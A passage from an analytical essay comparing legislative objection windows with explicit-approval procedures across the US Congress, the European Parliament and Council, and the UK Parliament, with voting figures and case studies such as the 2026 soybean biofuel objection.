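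The GAO repeated its view in March, and the Senate parliamentarian agreed in April. In May the Senate voted 51 to 46 that any action an agency submits as a rule qualifies for the fast track, and it passed the resolutions a day later. An objection window normally lets one party object to another's proposal, but here the new administration submitted its predecessor's decision so that Congress would strike it down.

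The other six disapprovals cancelled plans for managing federal land, the oldest from 2022. This time the GAO found, as the Republicans who asked it had argued, that the plans were rules. Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025) reports that 31 legal scholars protested to congressional leaders that the first of these findings contradicted long-standing interpretations of land-use plans.

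Revesz and his colleagues object that this method could reach back to 1996, when the Act passed. Agencies have issued many land-use plans since then without submitting them, and companies hold oil and gas leases that depend on those plans. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform told Brugger that the loophole would grow until it "functionally becomes lawmaking" by simple majority. Democrats also complain that the ban on similar rules could constrain later administrations.

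Supporters respond that the agencies created the problem. Joe Luppino-Esposito of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a right-leaning group that has lobbied for wider use of the Act since 2017, argues that agencies should submit such actions to Congress because only elected officials answer to voters for them. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate's environment committee, expected cases like the California waivers to be "very, very rare."

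The supporters are right that a review period is worthless if the agency can avoid it by calling its rule something else, since Congress cannot object in time to a document it never received. This is a reasonable defence of the land-plan disapprovals, which at least followed a GAO finding. It doesn't work well for the waiver disapprovals, because both of the officials Congress normally relies on to say what counts as a rule had said the waivers were not rules. Once a majority can overrule those officials, it decides for itself when its review period begins.

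Congress soon used the method again. In January 2023 the Biden administration had closed about 225,000 acres of national forest in Minnesota to new mining leases for 20 years, to protect the Boundary Waters, a wilderness of lakes and streams on the Canadian border. Pete Stauber, the Republican who sponsored the resolution disapproving the order, complained that the administration "didn't send it to the House and Senate." The GAO had made no finding on the order. The resolution passed the House 214 to 208 and the Senate 50 to 49, according to FOX 9's *Boundary Waters mining ban ends after Trump approves rolled back protections* (2026). Trump signed it in April 2026, more than three years after the order took effect.

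The disapproval did not by itself allow mining to begin. Twin Metals, whose Chilean parent wants to dig for copper and nickel near the Boundary Waters, lost its federal leases in 2022 in a separate decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump lifts ban on mining near Boundary Waters* (2026). The company must still win them back and obtain state permits, which could take years.

### The Iran agreement and the two-thirds rule

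In 2015 Congress created an objection window for a foreign agreement. The Obama administration was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and it did not plan to submit the result as a treaty. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which Obama signed in May, required him to send any deal to Congress and barred him from lifting statutory sanctions during a review period, which was 60 days for a deal submitted that summer. Congress could approve or disapprove the deal. If it did neither, the President could go ahead.

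Iran, the United States and five other powers concluded the deal on 14 July 2015. Unlike the Congressional Review Act, the Iran law did not protect a resolution of disapproval from a filibuster, so opponents first needed 60 votes to end debate. The vote on 10 September was 58 to 42, with all 54 Republicans and four Democrats voting to end debate. Two more attempts failed the following week, the review period ran out on 17 September, and the deal went ahead although neither house had approved it.

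Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. The table shows what the 58 to 42 split would produce under that threshold and at each step the review law required, assuming all 100 senators vote.

| Step | Votes needed in the Senate | Result with 58 opponents and 42 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| End debate on disapproval | 60 against the deal | Opponents are two short |
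| Pass the disapproval | 51 against the deal | Opponents have seven to spare |
| Override the President's veto | 67 against the deal, plus two-thirds of the House | Opponents are nine short |
| Approve the deal as a treaty | 67 for the deal | Supporters are 25 short |

Under the review law, the deal needed the support of only 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto. As a treaty it would have needed 67. Its 42 supporters were too few to approve a treaty but eight more than were needed to sustain a veto. A filibuster kept the disapproval resolution from reaching Obama, who had promised to veto it. With a fast track like the one for agency rules, the resolution could have passed the Senate and gone to him.

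The House would not have overridden a veto either. On 11 September it rejected a resolution to approve the deal by 269 to 162. If the same 431 members had voted on an override, it would have needed 288 votes, 19 more than the opponents had. Majorities of 269 in the House and 58 in the Senate opposed the deal, but under the review law their opposition had the same effect as if Congress had not acted.

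The comparison with a treaty is hypothetical because Obama never submitted one. In April, senators had also rejected an amendment that would have required them to treat the deal as a treaty. The September vote was on ending debate, and some senators might have voted differently on a treaty, but approval would have required 25 of the 58 opponents to change sides. It is harder to know what Obama would have done if he had needed 67 votes. He might have negotiated different terms, or avoided a treaty and used his existing powers from Congress to waive sanctions. In the second case, Congress would have lacked the say that the review law gave it, even though that law let the President prevail with only minority support.

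## Parliament's and the Council's power to block EU delegated acts

The European Parliament and the Council can each block a Commission delegated act without the other's agreement. The Commission cannot veto the Parliament's objection the way an American president can veto one from Congress. Even so, by its own count, the Parliament blocked only 16 delegated acts between December 2009 and July 2024, about one in every 107 it received.

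### From the Commission to a vote

Article 290 lets a law authorise the Commission to supplement or amend the law's non-essential parts. In July 2026, for example, the Commission used a delegated act to change the list of goods covered by the EU's deforestation law, which will require companies that sell goods such as soy, coffee, beef and palm oil to prove that their products did not cause deforestation. The act removed leather, retreaded tyres and car seats and added some palm oil derivatives (Abnett, 2026, *EU adds some palm oil products to deforestation law, removes leather*). It came into force on 18 September, according to Mondaq's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), so neither the Parliament nor the Council had blocked it.

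The Commission announced that act on 13 July, two days before the summer period in which it has agreed not to send delegated acts. More than half of the days between the announcement and 18 September fell within that period. The agreement controls only when an objection window opens, so once it is open, holidays still count towards the deadline, unlike in the American procedure.

In the Parliament, a delegated act goes to the committee responsible for the underlying law, which may propose a resolution objecting to it. Political groups can also table such motions. If the committee wants more time, its chair notifies the Council and the Commission on the Parliament's behalf, under the Parliament's rules of procedure (European Parliament, 2023). *Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking* (Kaeding, 2017) puts the usual maximum time for objecting at four months.

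One committee can extend the window, but only the full Parliament can object, and an objection needs a majority of all its members, about 360 votes. When 573 members voted on the hydrogen rules described below, objectors needed about 63 percent of the votes.

The Council needs a qualified majority to block a delegated act. Under Article 238 of the same treaty, when the Council is not acting on a Commission proposal, that means at least 72 percent of the governments (20 of the 27), representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Eight governments can therefore let an act through even if the other 19 want to block it.

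### Closing the window early

The Parliament can declare early that it has no objections when an act has to take effect before the objection window ends. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's files, records a 2014 case in which the institutions had three months to object to rules for a calculation due by 1 January 2015. The act had to enter into force before the three months were over.

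The responsible committee writes to the chair of the Conference of Committee Chairs, giving its reasons for recommending that the Parliament not object to the act. If none of the other chairs objects, the Parliament's President announces the recommendation to the full house. If a political group or a set minimum number of members objects within 24 hours, the Parliament votes on the recommendation. Otherwise, the Parliament is deemed to have approved it, and members can no longer propose to object to the act.

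In one such announcement, on 22 April 2024, the President explained in four sentences that the civil liberties committee recommended not opposing an act and that silence would count as approval after 24 hours (European Parliament's *Delegated acts (Rule 111(6))* (2024)). The Parliament's declaration looks like express approval, but it usually results from a second objection window, much shorter than the first. A member who misses the announcement loses a right to object that might otherwise have lasted for weeks. However, the blocking threshold is far lower in the second window, since one political group can force a vote, while an objection to the act itself needs about 360 members.

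The urgency procedure deals with the same problem by letting an act apply at once and having the Commission repeal it if either institution objects. A typical clause, Article 116 in *CHAPTER XI GENERAL PROVISIONS* of one EU law, also requires the Commission to give its reasons for using the procedure. In a *Statement of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission* on Article 290, the Commission has also committed to warning both institutions' secretariats informally as soon as it expects to use the procedure.

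Under the urgency procedure, the legislators keep their full right to object, and the Commission risks having to withdraw rules that people are already following. An early declaration removes that risk, but the Parliament has then reviewed the act in a hurry and given up its right to object. The Parliament has complained that the Commission several times asked for an early declaration when it could have used the urgency procedure. The Parliament made 36 early declarations on delegated acts in its 2019–2024 term, up from 30 in the previous term. It attributed the increase partly to the pandemic and other crises and partly to the Commission's habit of adopting acts late.

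### How often they object

The European Parliament received 166 delegated acts in the term that ended in 2014, 646 in the next and 901 in the one that ended in July 2024, according to its activity report for 2019–2024, *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*. It blocked 16 of these 1,713 acts, or 0.9 percent. A yearly chart in the same report adds up to 1,750 acts, but the rate is about 0.9 percent either way.

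This is roughly 24 times the rate at which Congress disapproves agency rules. Much of the gap may exist because so many American rules are routine, which enlarges the denominator. But the Parliament also doesn't need a president's signature, so its opportunities to block an act don't depend on a change of government.

According to Kaeding's data, 33 of the 545 acts that the Commission submitted between December 2009 and April 2017 drew a recorded motion to object, about 6 percent. Sixteen of the motions failed in committee, ten of them in the agriculture committee, and 11 failed in the full Parliament. The other six blocked acts on the definition of engineered nanomaterials, cadmium in lighting and displays, alcohol made from farm products, baby food, packaged investment products and a list of countries with a high risk of financial crime.

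Kaeding's count of six and the Parliament's total of 16 imply that the Parliament blocked ten of about 1,200 acts between the spring of 2017 and July 2024. That is a little under 0.9 percent, compared with 1.1 percent in the earlier period. The number of acts per year grew from four in 2010 to a peak of 230 in 2021.

The Parliament also voted down 15 objections in its 2019–2024 term. At most ten can have passed in those years, so at least three in five of the objections that came to a vote failed. These votes are useful evidence because in each one a majority had the act before it and declined to stop it. But even together with the early declarations and the successful objections, they cover only about 60 of the 901 acts. For the remaining 840 or so, the full Parliament recorded no position, and a committee may or may not have looked closely.

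The Council blocked two of the 545 acts Kaeding studied. One concerned the format of data on research spending. The other set standards for access to the secure service of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and was blocked because governments wanted more freedom to organise their own authorities for the service. Kaeding had expected the Council to object more often than the Parliament, because a few dozen governments can coordinate more easily than several hundred members. It did not, but his source for the Council's objections dates from September 2014 and could have missed later ones.

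| Procedure | Period | Acts received | Blocked | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated acts, Parliament | December 2009 to July 2024 | 1,713 | 16 | 0.9% | European Parliament |
| Delegated acts, Parliament | December 2009 to April 2017 | 545 | 6 | 1.1% | Kaeding |
| Delegated acts, Council | December 2009 to April 2017 | 545 | 2 | 0.4% | Kaeding |
| Older scrutiny procedure, Parliament | 2007 to 2024 | 1,976 | 19 | 1.0% | European Parliament |

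The last row of the table covers the regulatory procedure with scrutiny, which the EU introduced in 2006 and which some older laws still use. It lets the Parliament block a Commission measure only if the measure exceeds the Commission's powers, conflicts with the law behind it, or breaches the principles that limit EU action to what is necessary and what member states cannot do as well themselves. Article 290 removed this restriction, so the Parliament can object to a delegated act simply because it dislikes it. The objection rate stayed at around 1 percent. In 2019–2024 the Parliament blocked nine of 359 measures under the old procedure, a larger share than it has ever blocked of delegated acts. Both procedures require a majority of all members to object, and this requirement may have limited objections more than the permitted grounds did.

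The Parliament's treatment of implementing acts supports the same conclusion. These are rules on how to carry out an EU law, and the Parliament cannot block them. Under its current rules of procedure (European Parliament, 2025), it can only declare that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers or conflicts with EU law, and ask the Commission to withdraw or amend it. The Commission can refuse. The Parliament passed 50 such resolutions in its 2019–2024 term, more than three times the number of delegated acts it blocked in nearly 15 years.

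A resolution of this kind needs only a majority of the votes cast, and passing one has little consequence because the rule is unaffected. Given the 50 resolutions, it is hard to treat the 16 blocked acts as a measure of how often the Parliament disagrees with the Commission. The resolutions do not prove that the Parliament would have blocked more delegated acts under an easier threshold, because the subjects differ and the activity report gives no total for implementing acts to calculate a rate from.

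### The hydrogen rules of 2025

On 8 July 2025 the Commission presented a delegated act on low-carbon hydrogen. To count as low-carbon, hydrogen must have emissions 70 percent lower than fossil fuels, and the act set out how producers should calculate this. The Commission had revised its draft since the spring, but members of the industry committee still criticised the text, particularly those on the right.

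Agence Europe's *Several ECR MEPs reject delegated act on low carbon hydrogen* describes a motion to reject the act from members of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), a right-wing group. Among other complaints, they objected to the Commission's plan to wait until a 2028 revision to assess hydrogen made with electricity bought under contract from a nuclear plant. Patriots for Europe, another right-wing group, also moved to reject the act. The European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's largest group, had also criticised the rules but backed neither motion in committee.

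The full Parliament voted on 23 October, three and a half months after the Commission presented the act, and rejected the objection by 373 votes to 180, with 20 abstentions. In a written note accompanying the vote, the Commission confirmed that existing investments would stay protected if the rules changed, committed to treating technologies neutrally, and promised a method by the end of 2026 for hydrogen made with contracted nuclear and renewable electricity (Agence Europe, *MEPs back delegated act on low-carbon hydrogen*, 2025).

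The critics had therefore gained an earlier date on the nuclear question without blocking anything. We can't tell how many votes the note changed. The EPP had already declined to support the motions in committee, and the objection would have needed twice as many supporters to succeed. But only the EPP had enough members to make up the difference by itself, which gave the Commission a reason to satisfy it.

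A written promise gives the Parliament less than an amended act would. The objection window has closed, so members cannot object to the 2025 rules if the Commission misses its date. They could still revoke the Commission's power to make such rules, but that would be a drastic response to a late document. The hydrogen case still appears in the statistics as another failed objection.

### The soybean vote of 2026

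The next summer the Parliament did block an act on biofuels. EU countries have renewable energy targets, and fuel made from crops can count towards them. But when farmers use existing fields to grow fuel, food production may move into forests or drained peatland, which regulators call indirect land-use change. Under rules from 2019, a crop is high-risk if its planted area is growing by more than 1 percent a year and more than 10 percent of its expansion has been on land that stores a lot of carbon. Fuels from high-risk crops gradually stop counting towards the targets by 2030.

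So far only palm oil has met this test. The Commission's 2019 assessment, based on data since 2008, put soybeans at 8 percent. In 2025 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled on the EU's system, and the Commission responded with a delegated act on 10 April 2026 that measured expansion from 2014 instead. On that basis the figure for soybeans was 14.1 percent, according to G4Food's *Brazilia cere UE să refacă regulile pentru biocombustibilii din soia*, and soybean fuel would also have met the test.

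Biofuels International's *European Parliament urged to safeguard the EU’s strategic soy supply chains* (2026) reported that the industry committee supported an objection from the EPP and the ECR. On 8 July the full Parliament adopted it by 388 votes to 248, with 24 abstentions. According to the official summary, the European Parliament's *Introducing a trajectory to gradually decrease the contribution of high indirect land-use* (2026), Parliament objected that the WTO ruling had not required the change of starting year. It also objected that the calculation overstated how much land soybeans had taken because it ignored double cropping, where farmers harvest two crops a year from the same field. Parliament added that the Commission had shown no evidence that soybeans grown in the EU pushed farming into forests, and that the EU wants to grow more soybeans because it produces only about 6 percent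 of what it consumes.

HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)* (2026) breaks the vote down by group. The EPP cast 159 of the 388 votes in favour, and every ECR and Patriots member who voted supported the objection. No member of the Greens or The Left voted for it. Among the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the main centre-left group, 27 voted for it and 94 against. Across all groups, 59 members did not vote. The objection passed with nearly thirty votes more than it needed, so it would have failed if one in five of the EPP members who supported it had not voted.

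Since the act never entered into force, the 2019 rules still apply and only palm oil is classified as high-risk. The Parliament supported other parts of the act, including the phase-out of palm oil fuels and repairs to the certification scheme for low-risk crops, both of which it described as necessary responses to the WTO ruling. But it could not remove the soybean provision alone, so its objection blocked those parts too. In its resolution, it asked the Commission to reintroduce them in a revised act "without delay".

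Losing the rest of the act may be expensive. The campaign group T&E warned that Indonesia could impose retaliatory penalties on the EU, and the headline of Biofuels International's *EU Parliament biofuels blunder could expose EU to billions a year* (2026) puts the possible cost in the billions. T&E regards soybeans as a leading cause of deforestation and opposed the result, so its estimate may be too high. But its point about the WTO corrections is sound, because the Parliament itself had called them necessary.

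Unlike an American agency whose rule has been disapproved, the Commission may adopt a similar act again. La Capital's *El aceite de soja no será considerado de alto riesgo ILUC* describes preparing a new version as a power that the Commission keeps, which is more accurate than G4Food's statement that the Commission must now do so. The Parliament can only invite the Commission to act. In September Brazil was still pressing for a separate assessment of each producing region, instead of the Commission's worldwide estimate for soybeans. Its environment minister argued that the Brazilian figure was far below 10 percent.

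The companies with the most at stake could not object to the act themselves, but they knew about it early. Gustavo Idígoras, who heads Argentina's oilseed industry chamber, told Perfil that his side had worked on the issue for four months with the Argentine foreign ministry, EU governments, members of the Parliament and European industry (Perfil's *Alivio para el agro*). The campaign therefore began around March, a month before the Commission adopted the act and the objection window could open. The provincial government of Santa Fe had estimated that the act endangered biodiesel exports worth 390 million dollars a year.

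### The count since 2024

The soybean vote brings the number of delegated acts the Parliament has blocked to at least 17. Failed objections since 2024 include the one on hydrogen and three motions on 26 November 2025 against an act changing the definition of prohibited weapons. The European Parliament's *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)* (2025) attributes the three motions to The Left, the S&D and the Greens. HowTheyVote.eu also lists an objection to an act on defence investments under InvestEU, an EU investment programme, on the same day as the hydrogen vote.

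If the Commission has kept up the pace of about 180 acts a year, the Parliament had received roughly 360 more by the summer of 2026. Seventeen blocked acts would then be 0.8 percent of the total. If these records missed three objections, the rate would rise only to about 1 percent.

The 360-vote threshold favours the EPP in the present Parliament. At the time of the soybean vote, the EPP had 185 members, the four groups to its left had a total of 311, and the three to its right had 196. Neither side can reach 360 without the EPP, so an objection that the EPP opposes can pass only if left and right vote together.

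## What explicit approval requires and how often it is refused

The European Parliament blocks about one delegated act in a hundred, and blocking one takes about 360 votes. Most of the EU's international agreements need the Parliament's consent before the Council can conclude them. Between July 2019 and July 2024 the Parliament held 120 of these consent votes and refused none. It therefore refused agreements that needed its approval less often than it blocked acts that could take effect without a vote.

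Affirmative consent still gives the Parliament three advantages over an objection window. It is clear whose approval the agreement needs, and members have to vote for it on the record. If they never vote, the Council cannot conclude the agreement, so a member who wants to stop it doesn't have to act before a deadline.

Members can use this power while the Commission is still negotiating. They pass resolutions and interim reports that set out what they expect from an agreement, which the Commission has a reason to heed. The Parliament thinks better cooperation with the Commission may partly explain why it refused nothing. If so, it had less to refuse because the Commission anticipated its objections, and anticipation also explains some of the missing objections at NATO. But a parliament that never read the agreements closely would also refuse nothing, so we can't tell from the total alone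 which happened.

The Parliament has refused consent before. In January 2012 the EU signed the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), which set common standards against counterfeit goods and online copyright infringement. Critics feared it would push internet providers to police their customers, and protesters marched in many European cities that February. On 4 July the Parliament voted 478 to 39 against consent, with 165 abstentions, and the agreement never took effect.

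### Instruments that stand and instruments that need a yes

The United Kingdom uses both defaults for statutory instruments, the rules that ministers write under powers Parliament has given them. A "made negative" instrument is law once a minister signs it, and either House of Parliament can annul it within 40 days. A "draft affirmative" instrument cannot become law until the Commons, and usually the Lords, have approved it. The Act that grants the power generally fixes the procedure, sometimes decades before a minister uses it.

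Ministers laid 459 instruments before Parliament between November 2023 and early May 2024. These included 270 made negative instruments and 136 draft affirmative instruments (Matthew England, *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24*, 2024).

Parliament almost never rejects either kind of instrument. Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, said in a 2016 lecture that one House or the other had rejected 17 of the 170,000 instruments created since 1950, according to Hodder Education's *The dangers of delegated legislation*. That is one in 10,000, a quarter of the rate at which Congress disapproves agency rules.

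Hansard's *HL Deb 06 March 2002 vol 632 cc23-5WA* (2002) contains an official list of rejections from 1945 to March 2002. The list may be incomplete, and it includes some documents that are not strictly statutory instruments. It has 17 entries for the Commons, but in six of them the government itself moved the motion. Four of those six came on one day in 1969, when ministers asked MPs not to approve the draft constituency boundaries that they had laid.

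The Commons last annulled an instrument on 24 October 1979, over the price of paraffin, without a formal count of votes. It last refused to approve a draft instrument on 24 July 1978, when MPs voted down a scheme for dock labour. In 1996 it also refused to approve a proposed railway under a separate transport law. Nobody kept the records needed to calculate a rejection rate for each procedure, so we can't tell which one leads to rejection more often.

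Objecting is difficult in the Commons. An MP who wants to annul an instrument tables a motion called a prayer, but the government controls the timetable and decides whether the House debates it. Vangimalla and West (2022), in *Living on a prayer (motion)*, found that ministers laid 904 made negative instruments in the 2019–21 session and that MPs prayed against 13. The Commons debated eight of these, five of them after the 40 days had run out. After that point, MPs can only ask for the instrument to be revoked, and the legal effect of such a vote is untested. NATO's Secretary General, by contrast, cannot block a member's letter of objection.

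Peers have more control over their timetable, and they have occasionally refused approval. Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments* (2015) lists three refusals between the Second World War and 2010, the last in March 2007 over an order on gambling. In October 2015 the Lords declined to approve cuts to tax credits, a benefit for people on low incomes, until ministers had met certain conditions. The Chancellor dropped the cuts a month later.

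The Lords nearly lost their power to refuse because of this. After the defeat, the government asked Lord Strathclyde, a former leader of the House, for a review, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Delegated Legislation and Parliament* (2016). The *Strathclyde Review* (2015) recommended a procedure in which the Commons could vote a second time and override the Lords. Ministers did not legislate for this procedure, but peers had learned that they might lose their veto if they used it.

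Peers have tried to stop instruments since then and failed every time. UK Parliament's *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law rejected (House of Lords)* records nine defeated motions against draft affirmative instruments between December 2018 and July 2025. Two of them came in 2025, one in April against cuts to farm payments and one in July against regulations on foreign powers and newspaper mergers. UK Parliament's *Draft affirmative Work packages* lists 1,667 instruments of this type, so if the two records cover the same years, about one in 185 drew a motion to stop it and none was blocked.

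The need for approval may matter more before the vote than during it. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments checks the legal and drafting quality of instruments, but not their policy. Its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* reports that it examined 1,324 instruments in the 2024–26 session and drew Parliament's attention to 138. Only one of those was a draft affirmative instrument, an order on ministers' salaries that seemed to apply retrospectively. Departments routinely send draft affirmative instruments to the committee's lawyers before laying them, so the lawyers can catch mistakes early, whereas a made negative instrument is already law when the committee finds a mistake in it.

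### Treaties that Parliament may delay

Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the UK government must lay a treaty that needs ratification before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and can ratify it if neither House votes against it. UK Parliament's *Treaty* explains that if the Commons votes against the treaty, ministers must give their reasons for going ahead, which starts another 21 sitting days. The Commons could therefore block a treaty indefinitely by voting against it each time. If only the Lords object, the government can ratify after publishing its reasons.

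Lord Goldsmith, who then chaired the Lords committee that examines treaties, notes in *Treaty scrutiny* (2025) that the Commons has never used this power and the Lords have voted against a treaty once. That vote, in January 2024, concerned an agreement to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, and the government ratified it three months later. UK Parliament's *Considered by the International Agreements Committee (IAC)* has 156 entries since January 2021.

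MPs can vote against a treaty in time only if the government schedules a debate. James's *International Agreements* reports that the government refused to schedule one on the Rwanda treaty, although the Commons Home Affairs Committee had asked for it. The government, which wants the treaty, therefore decides whether MPs get a chance to object.

The government also controls how long Parliament has to read a treaty. Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026) reproduces a Lords debate of March 2026 in which Goldsmith complained that ministers had refused extra days for the 2025 treaty transferring the Chagos Archipelago to Mauritius. They refused even though they accepted that public interest was high and ratification was not urgent. Goldsmith's committee had just over three weeks to write its report. Another member admitted, "with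 some shame", that the committee had once reported on a treaty without taking any evidence. The committee gets three to four months for free trade agreements because it sees the text after signature but before the objection period starts. This gave it time for a full inquiry into the agreement with India.

Ministers can avoid the window by choosing a memorandum of understanding, which is not legally binding, instead of a treaty. The Rwanda scheme began this way. The 2010 Act also allows a minister to ratify a treaty without laying it before Parliament.

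The procedures for instruments and treaties compare as follows.

| | Made negative instrument | Draft affirmative instrument | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default outcome | It stays law | It never becomes law | The government may ratify it |
| What Parliament can do | Either House can annul it within 40 days | The Commons, and usually the Lords, must approve it | Either House can vote against it within 21 sitting days, but only the Commons can delay it |
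| Recent volume | 270 from November 2023 to May 2024 | 136 from November 2023 to May 2024 | 156 entries for the Lords committee since January 2021 |
| Last defeat in the Commons | October 1979 | July 1978, or July 1996 counting the railway | None |
| Last defeat in the Lords | February 2000 | October 2015 | January 2024 |
| Source | England, Hansard | England, Hansard, House of Lords Constitution Committee | Goldsmith, UK Parliament |

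MPs once had the right to approve or reject a treaty, the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and they rejected it three times in 2019. In January 2020, a newly elected House of Commons voted 347 to 251 against an amendment that would have required its approval for the trade treaty that followed, according to the Hansard Society's *Parliament's role in scrutinising the UK-EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement*.

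The Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy's *House of Lords International Agreements Committee inquiry on Review of treaty scrutiny* (2025) argues for giving Parliament full approval powers. Ministers reply that they need flexibility to strike deals, and that Parliament can examine any law needed to carry out a treaty. Goldsmith answers that many treaties need no new law, and that when they do, the policy is fixed before the bill reaches Parliament. He also notes that most other countries require their legislature's consent to at least some treaties.

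The European Parliament's 120 votes give a little support to both supporters and opponents of requiring explicit approval. The EU did not lose a single agreement in five years through Parliament's power to refuse, so the fear of losing deals looks exaggerated. But refusals can't be the main benefit of the power either, so that benefit would have to come earlier, during negotiations. Several peers thought it useful for a British negotiator to be able to say that a demand "will not wash in Westminster".

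### Proposals that nobody votes on

A proposal that needs explicit approval can fail because it is refused or because no one ever puts it to a vote. During the European Parliament's 2019–2024 term, the EU adopted 415 ordinary laws, and the Commission withdrew 43 proposals, some at the Parliament's request. The laws passed in that term included one on the number of women on company boards, which the Council had blocked for ten years.

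In the United States, far more treaties have failed through Senate delay than by a vote. The Senate has voted down only about twenty in its history and approved more than 1,500. By the start of this century, presidents had withdrawn about 85 because the Senate had not finished considering them. That figure excludes treaties that were still pending. Unlike a bill, a treaty doesn't lapse when a Congress ends, so it can stay with the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee for decades.

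Two of the rare rejections show how the two-thirds rule works. In October 1999, a treaty banning all nuclear tests lost in the Senate, with 48 votes for and 51 against. In December 2012, a convention on the rights of disabled people won 61 votes to 38 but failed because it needed 66, two-thirds of the 99 senators voting.

President Clinton sent the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to the Senate in October 1994. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it in 2004 and again in 2007, but neither approval led to a vote in the full Senate. President Truman submitted the Genocide Convention in 1949, and the Senate did not approve it until 1986. A count of refusals made in 1985 would have left out the Genocide Convention, although the Senate had kept the United States out of it for 36 years.

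When the Senate leaves a treaty without a vote, senators who oppose it can keep it from passing without opposing it in public. Similarly, a reluctant NATO government can let a text pass without supporting it in public. A record of affirmative consent therefore shows who said yes, but not always who prevented approval.

### The REINS proposal

Some members of Congress want to apply this default to costly regulations. The proposed Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny (REINS) Act would reverse how the Congressional Review Act treats major rules. A major rule would not take effect unless both houses passed a resolution approving it within 70 of their working days and the President signed it. In an emergency, the President could put a rule into force for 90 days. The bill would also limit Senate debate so that a minority could not block approval with a filibuster.

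The House passed versions of the bill in December 2011, by 241 votes to 184, and in June 2023, by 221 to 210, but the Senate passed neither.

Supporters argue that elected legislators should answer for the costliest rules, and that Congress has handed too much of its work to agencies. They can also point out that under the existing objection window, a president can protect his own rules by vetoing Congress's disapproval. Under REINS a veto would no longer help him, because opponents would only need to withhold approval.

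Opponents of REINS reply that one house could then stop a rule by itself, even a rule that carries out a law both houses passed years before. They also see the bill as a return to the kind of congressional veto that the Supreme Court ended in 1983. Supporters answer that it meets the Court's objection, since an approval would pass both houses and go to the President like any other law. Opponents also doubt that Congress has the time or expertise to judge dozens of technical rules a year. Because repealing a rule normally takes another rule, a president who wanted to deregulate would need approval for larger repeals too.

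Congress disapproved two of the more than 100 major rules that Revesz and his colleagues counted in the lookback period at the end of the Biden administration. Republicans held the House throughout that period, so under REINS all of those rules would have needed a Republican House's approval. The House would surely have approved some of them, because many major rules are routine, such as the yearly changes to what Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pays hospitals. But many of the others would probably have failed.

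The case for accountability is strongest if members vote. The limits on debate would make a vote more likely, but a majority that dislikes a rule can still gain from letting the 70 days run out, because the rule would then fail without any member having voted against it.

### When approval becomes a formality

Explicit approval has value only if the approver considers the proposal before it takes effect and can refuse it. Legislatures have adopted several procedures that keep the vote but weaken one or both of these conditions.

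MPs can approve proposals in bundles. On 21 July 1978 the Deputy Speaker of the Commons put six approval motions to MPs as one question, "to save the time of the House", according to Hansard's *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 c1105* (1978). MPs could still pick out an instrument they cared about, and three days later they refused the dock labour scheme. A single instrument can also bundle several proposals, because Parliament generally has to accept or reject it whole. Westminster Brief's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill [HL]* tracks a bill that would let Parliament approve instruments on condition that they are changed. The Lords passed the bill in June 2025 and it reached the Commons that July, but the Commons did not debate it.

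Approval can also come after an agreement takes effect. Of the 120 agreements on which the European Parliament voted in its 2019–2024 term, 32 already applied provisionally, in whole or in part. The Parliament said this "effectively eroded its prerogatives". The largest was the trade agreement with the United Kingdom. Negotiators finished it a week before the end of the post-Brexit transition, the two sides signed it on 30 December 2020, and it applied from 1 January 2021. The Parliament consented on 28 April. By then a refusal would have cut off trade terms that firms had used for almost four months.

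Provisional application reverses the default for as long as it lasts. If the Parliament does nothing, the agreement stays in use.

A late refusal can still have some effect. In December 2011 the European Parliament voted 326 to 296 to refuse consent to a one-year extension of a fisheries deal with Morocco. European boats had been fishing under the extension since February. Morocco then ordered them out of its waters, two and a half months before the extension was due to end.

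British ministers use a similar procedure for urgent instruments. A "made affirmative" instrument takes effect before Parliament approves it, but lapses if approval does not come within a set period, usually 28 or 40 days. Only seven of the 459 instruments in England's count were of this kind. Because Parliament can end such a rule by doing nothing, it has more protection than under the EU's provisional application.

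Laws that implement a treaty also come late. In the Lords debate of March 2026, the minister replying for the government agreed that such laws are no substitute for scrutinising the treaty itself. She said members often end up "debating whether you should do the treaty in the first place", and ministers have to tell them that Parliament has already voted on that (Parallel Parliament, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate*, 2026).

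Approval can also become a habit. In July 1979 the MP Nigel Spearing said the previous government had put an approval order last on the day's business and the House had "nodded it through at midnight or 2 a.m." (Hansard, *HC Deb 16 July 1979 vol 970 cc1249-53*). Today the Commons usually sends these instruments to committees of 16 to 18 MPs, and party whips effectively choose the members. Between November 2023 and May 2024 it debated 154 instruments in such committees and six in the chamber.

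Vangimalla and West compared how long the Commons debated each kind of instrument in 2019–21. The median debate on an instrument that needed approval lasted 20 minutes, and 37 debates ended within ten minutes. The median debate on a made negative instrument, where silence would have been enough, lasted 70 minutes, and the shortest lasted about 25. In the Lords, the medians were 46 minutes for instruments that needed approval and 76 minutes for made negative instruments.

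The comparison favours the objection window because MPs debate a made negative instrument only when somebody asks for a debate, whereas they must debate every instrument that needs approval. Including the hundreds of made negative instruments that got no debate would reduce the median for that procedure to zero. The 20-minute debates may also be long enough for many of the instruments. But an MP who tables a prayer has probably read the instrument, while one whom the whips put on a committee may not have.

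## What happened when the default was reversed

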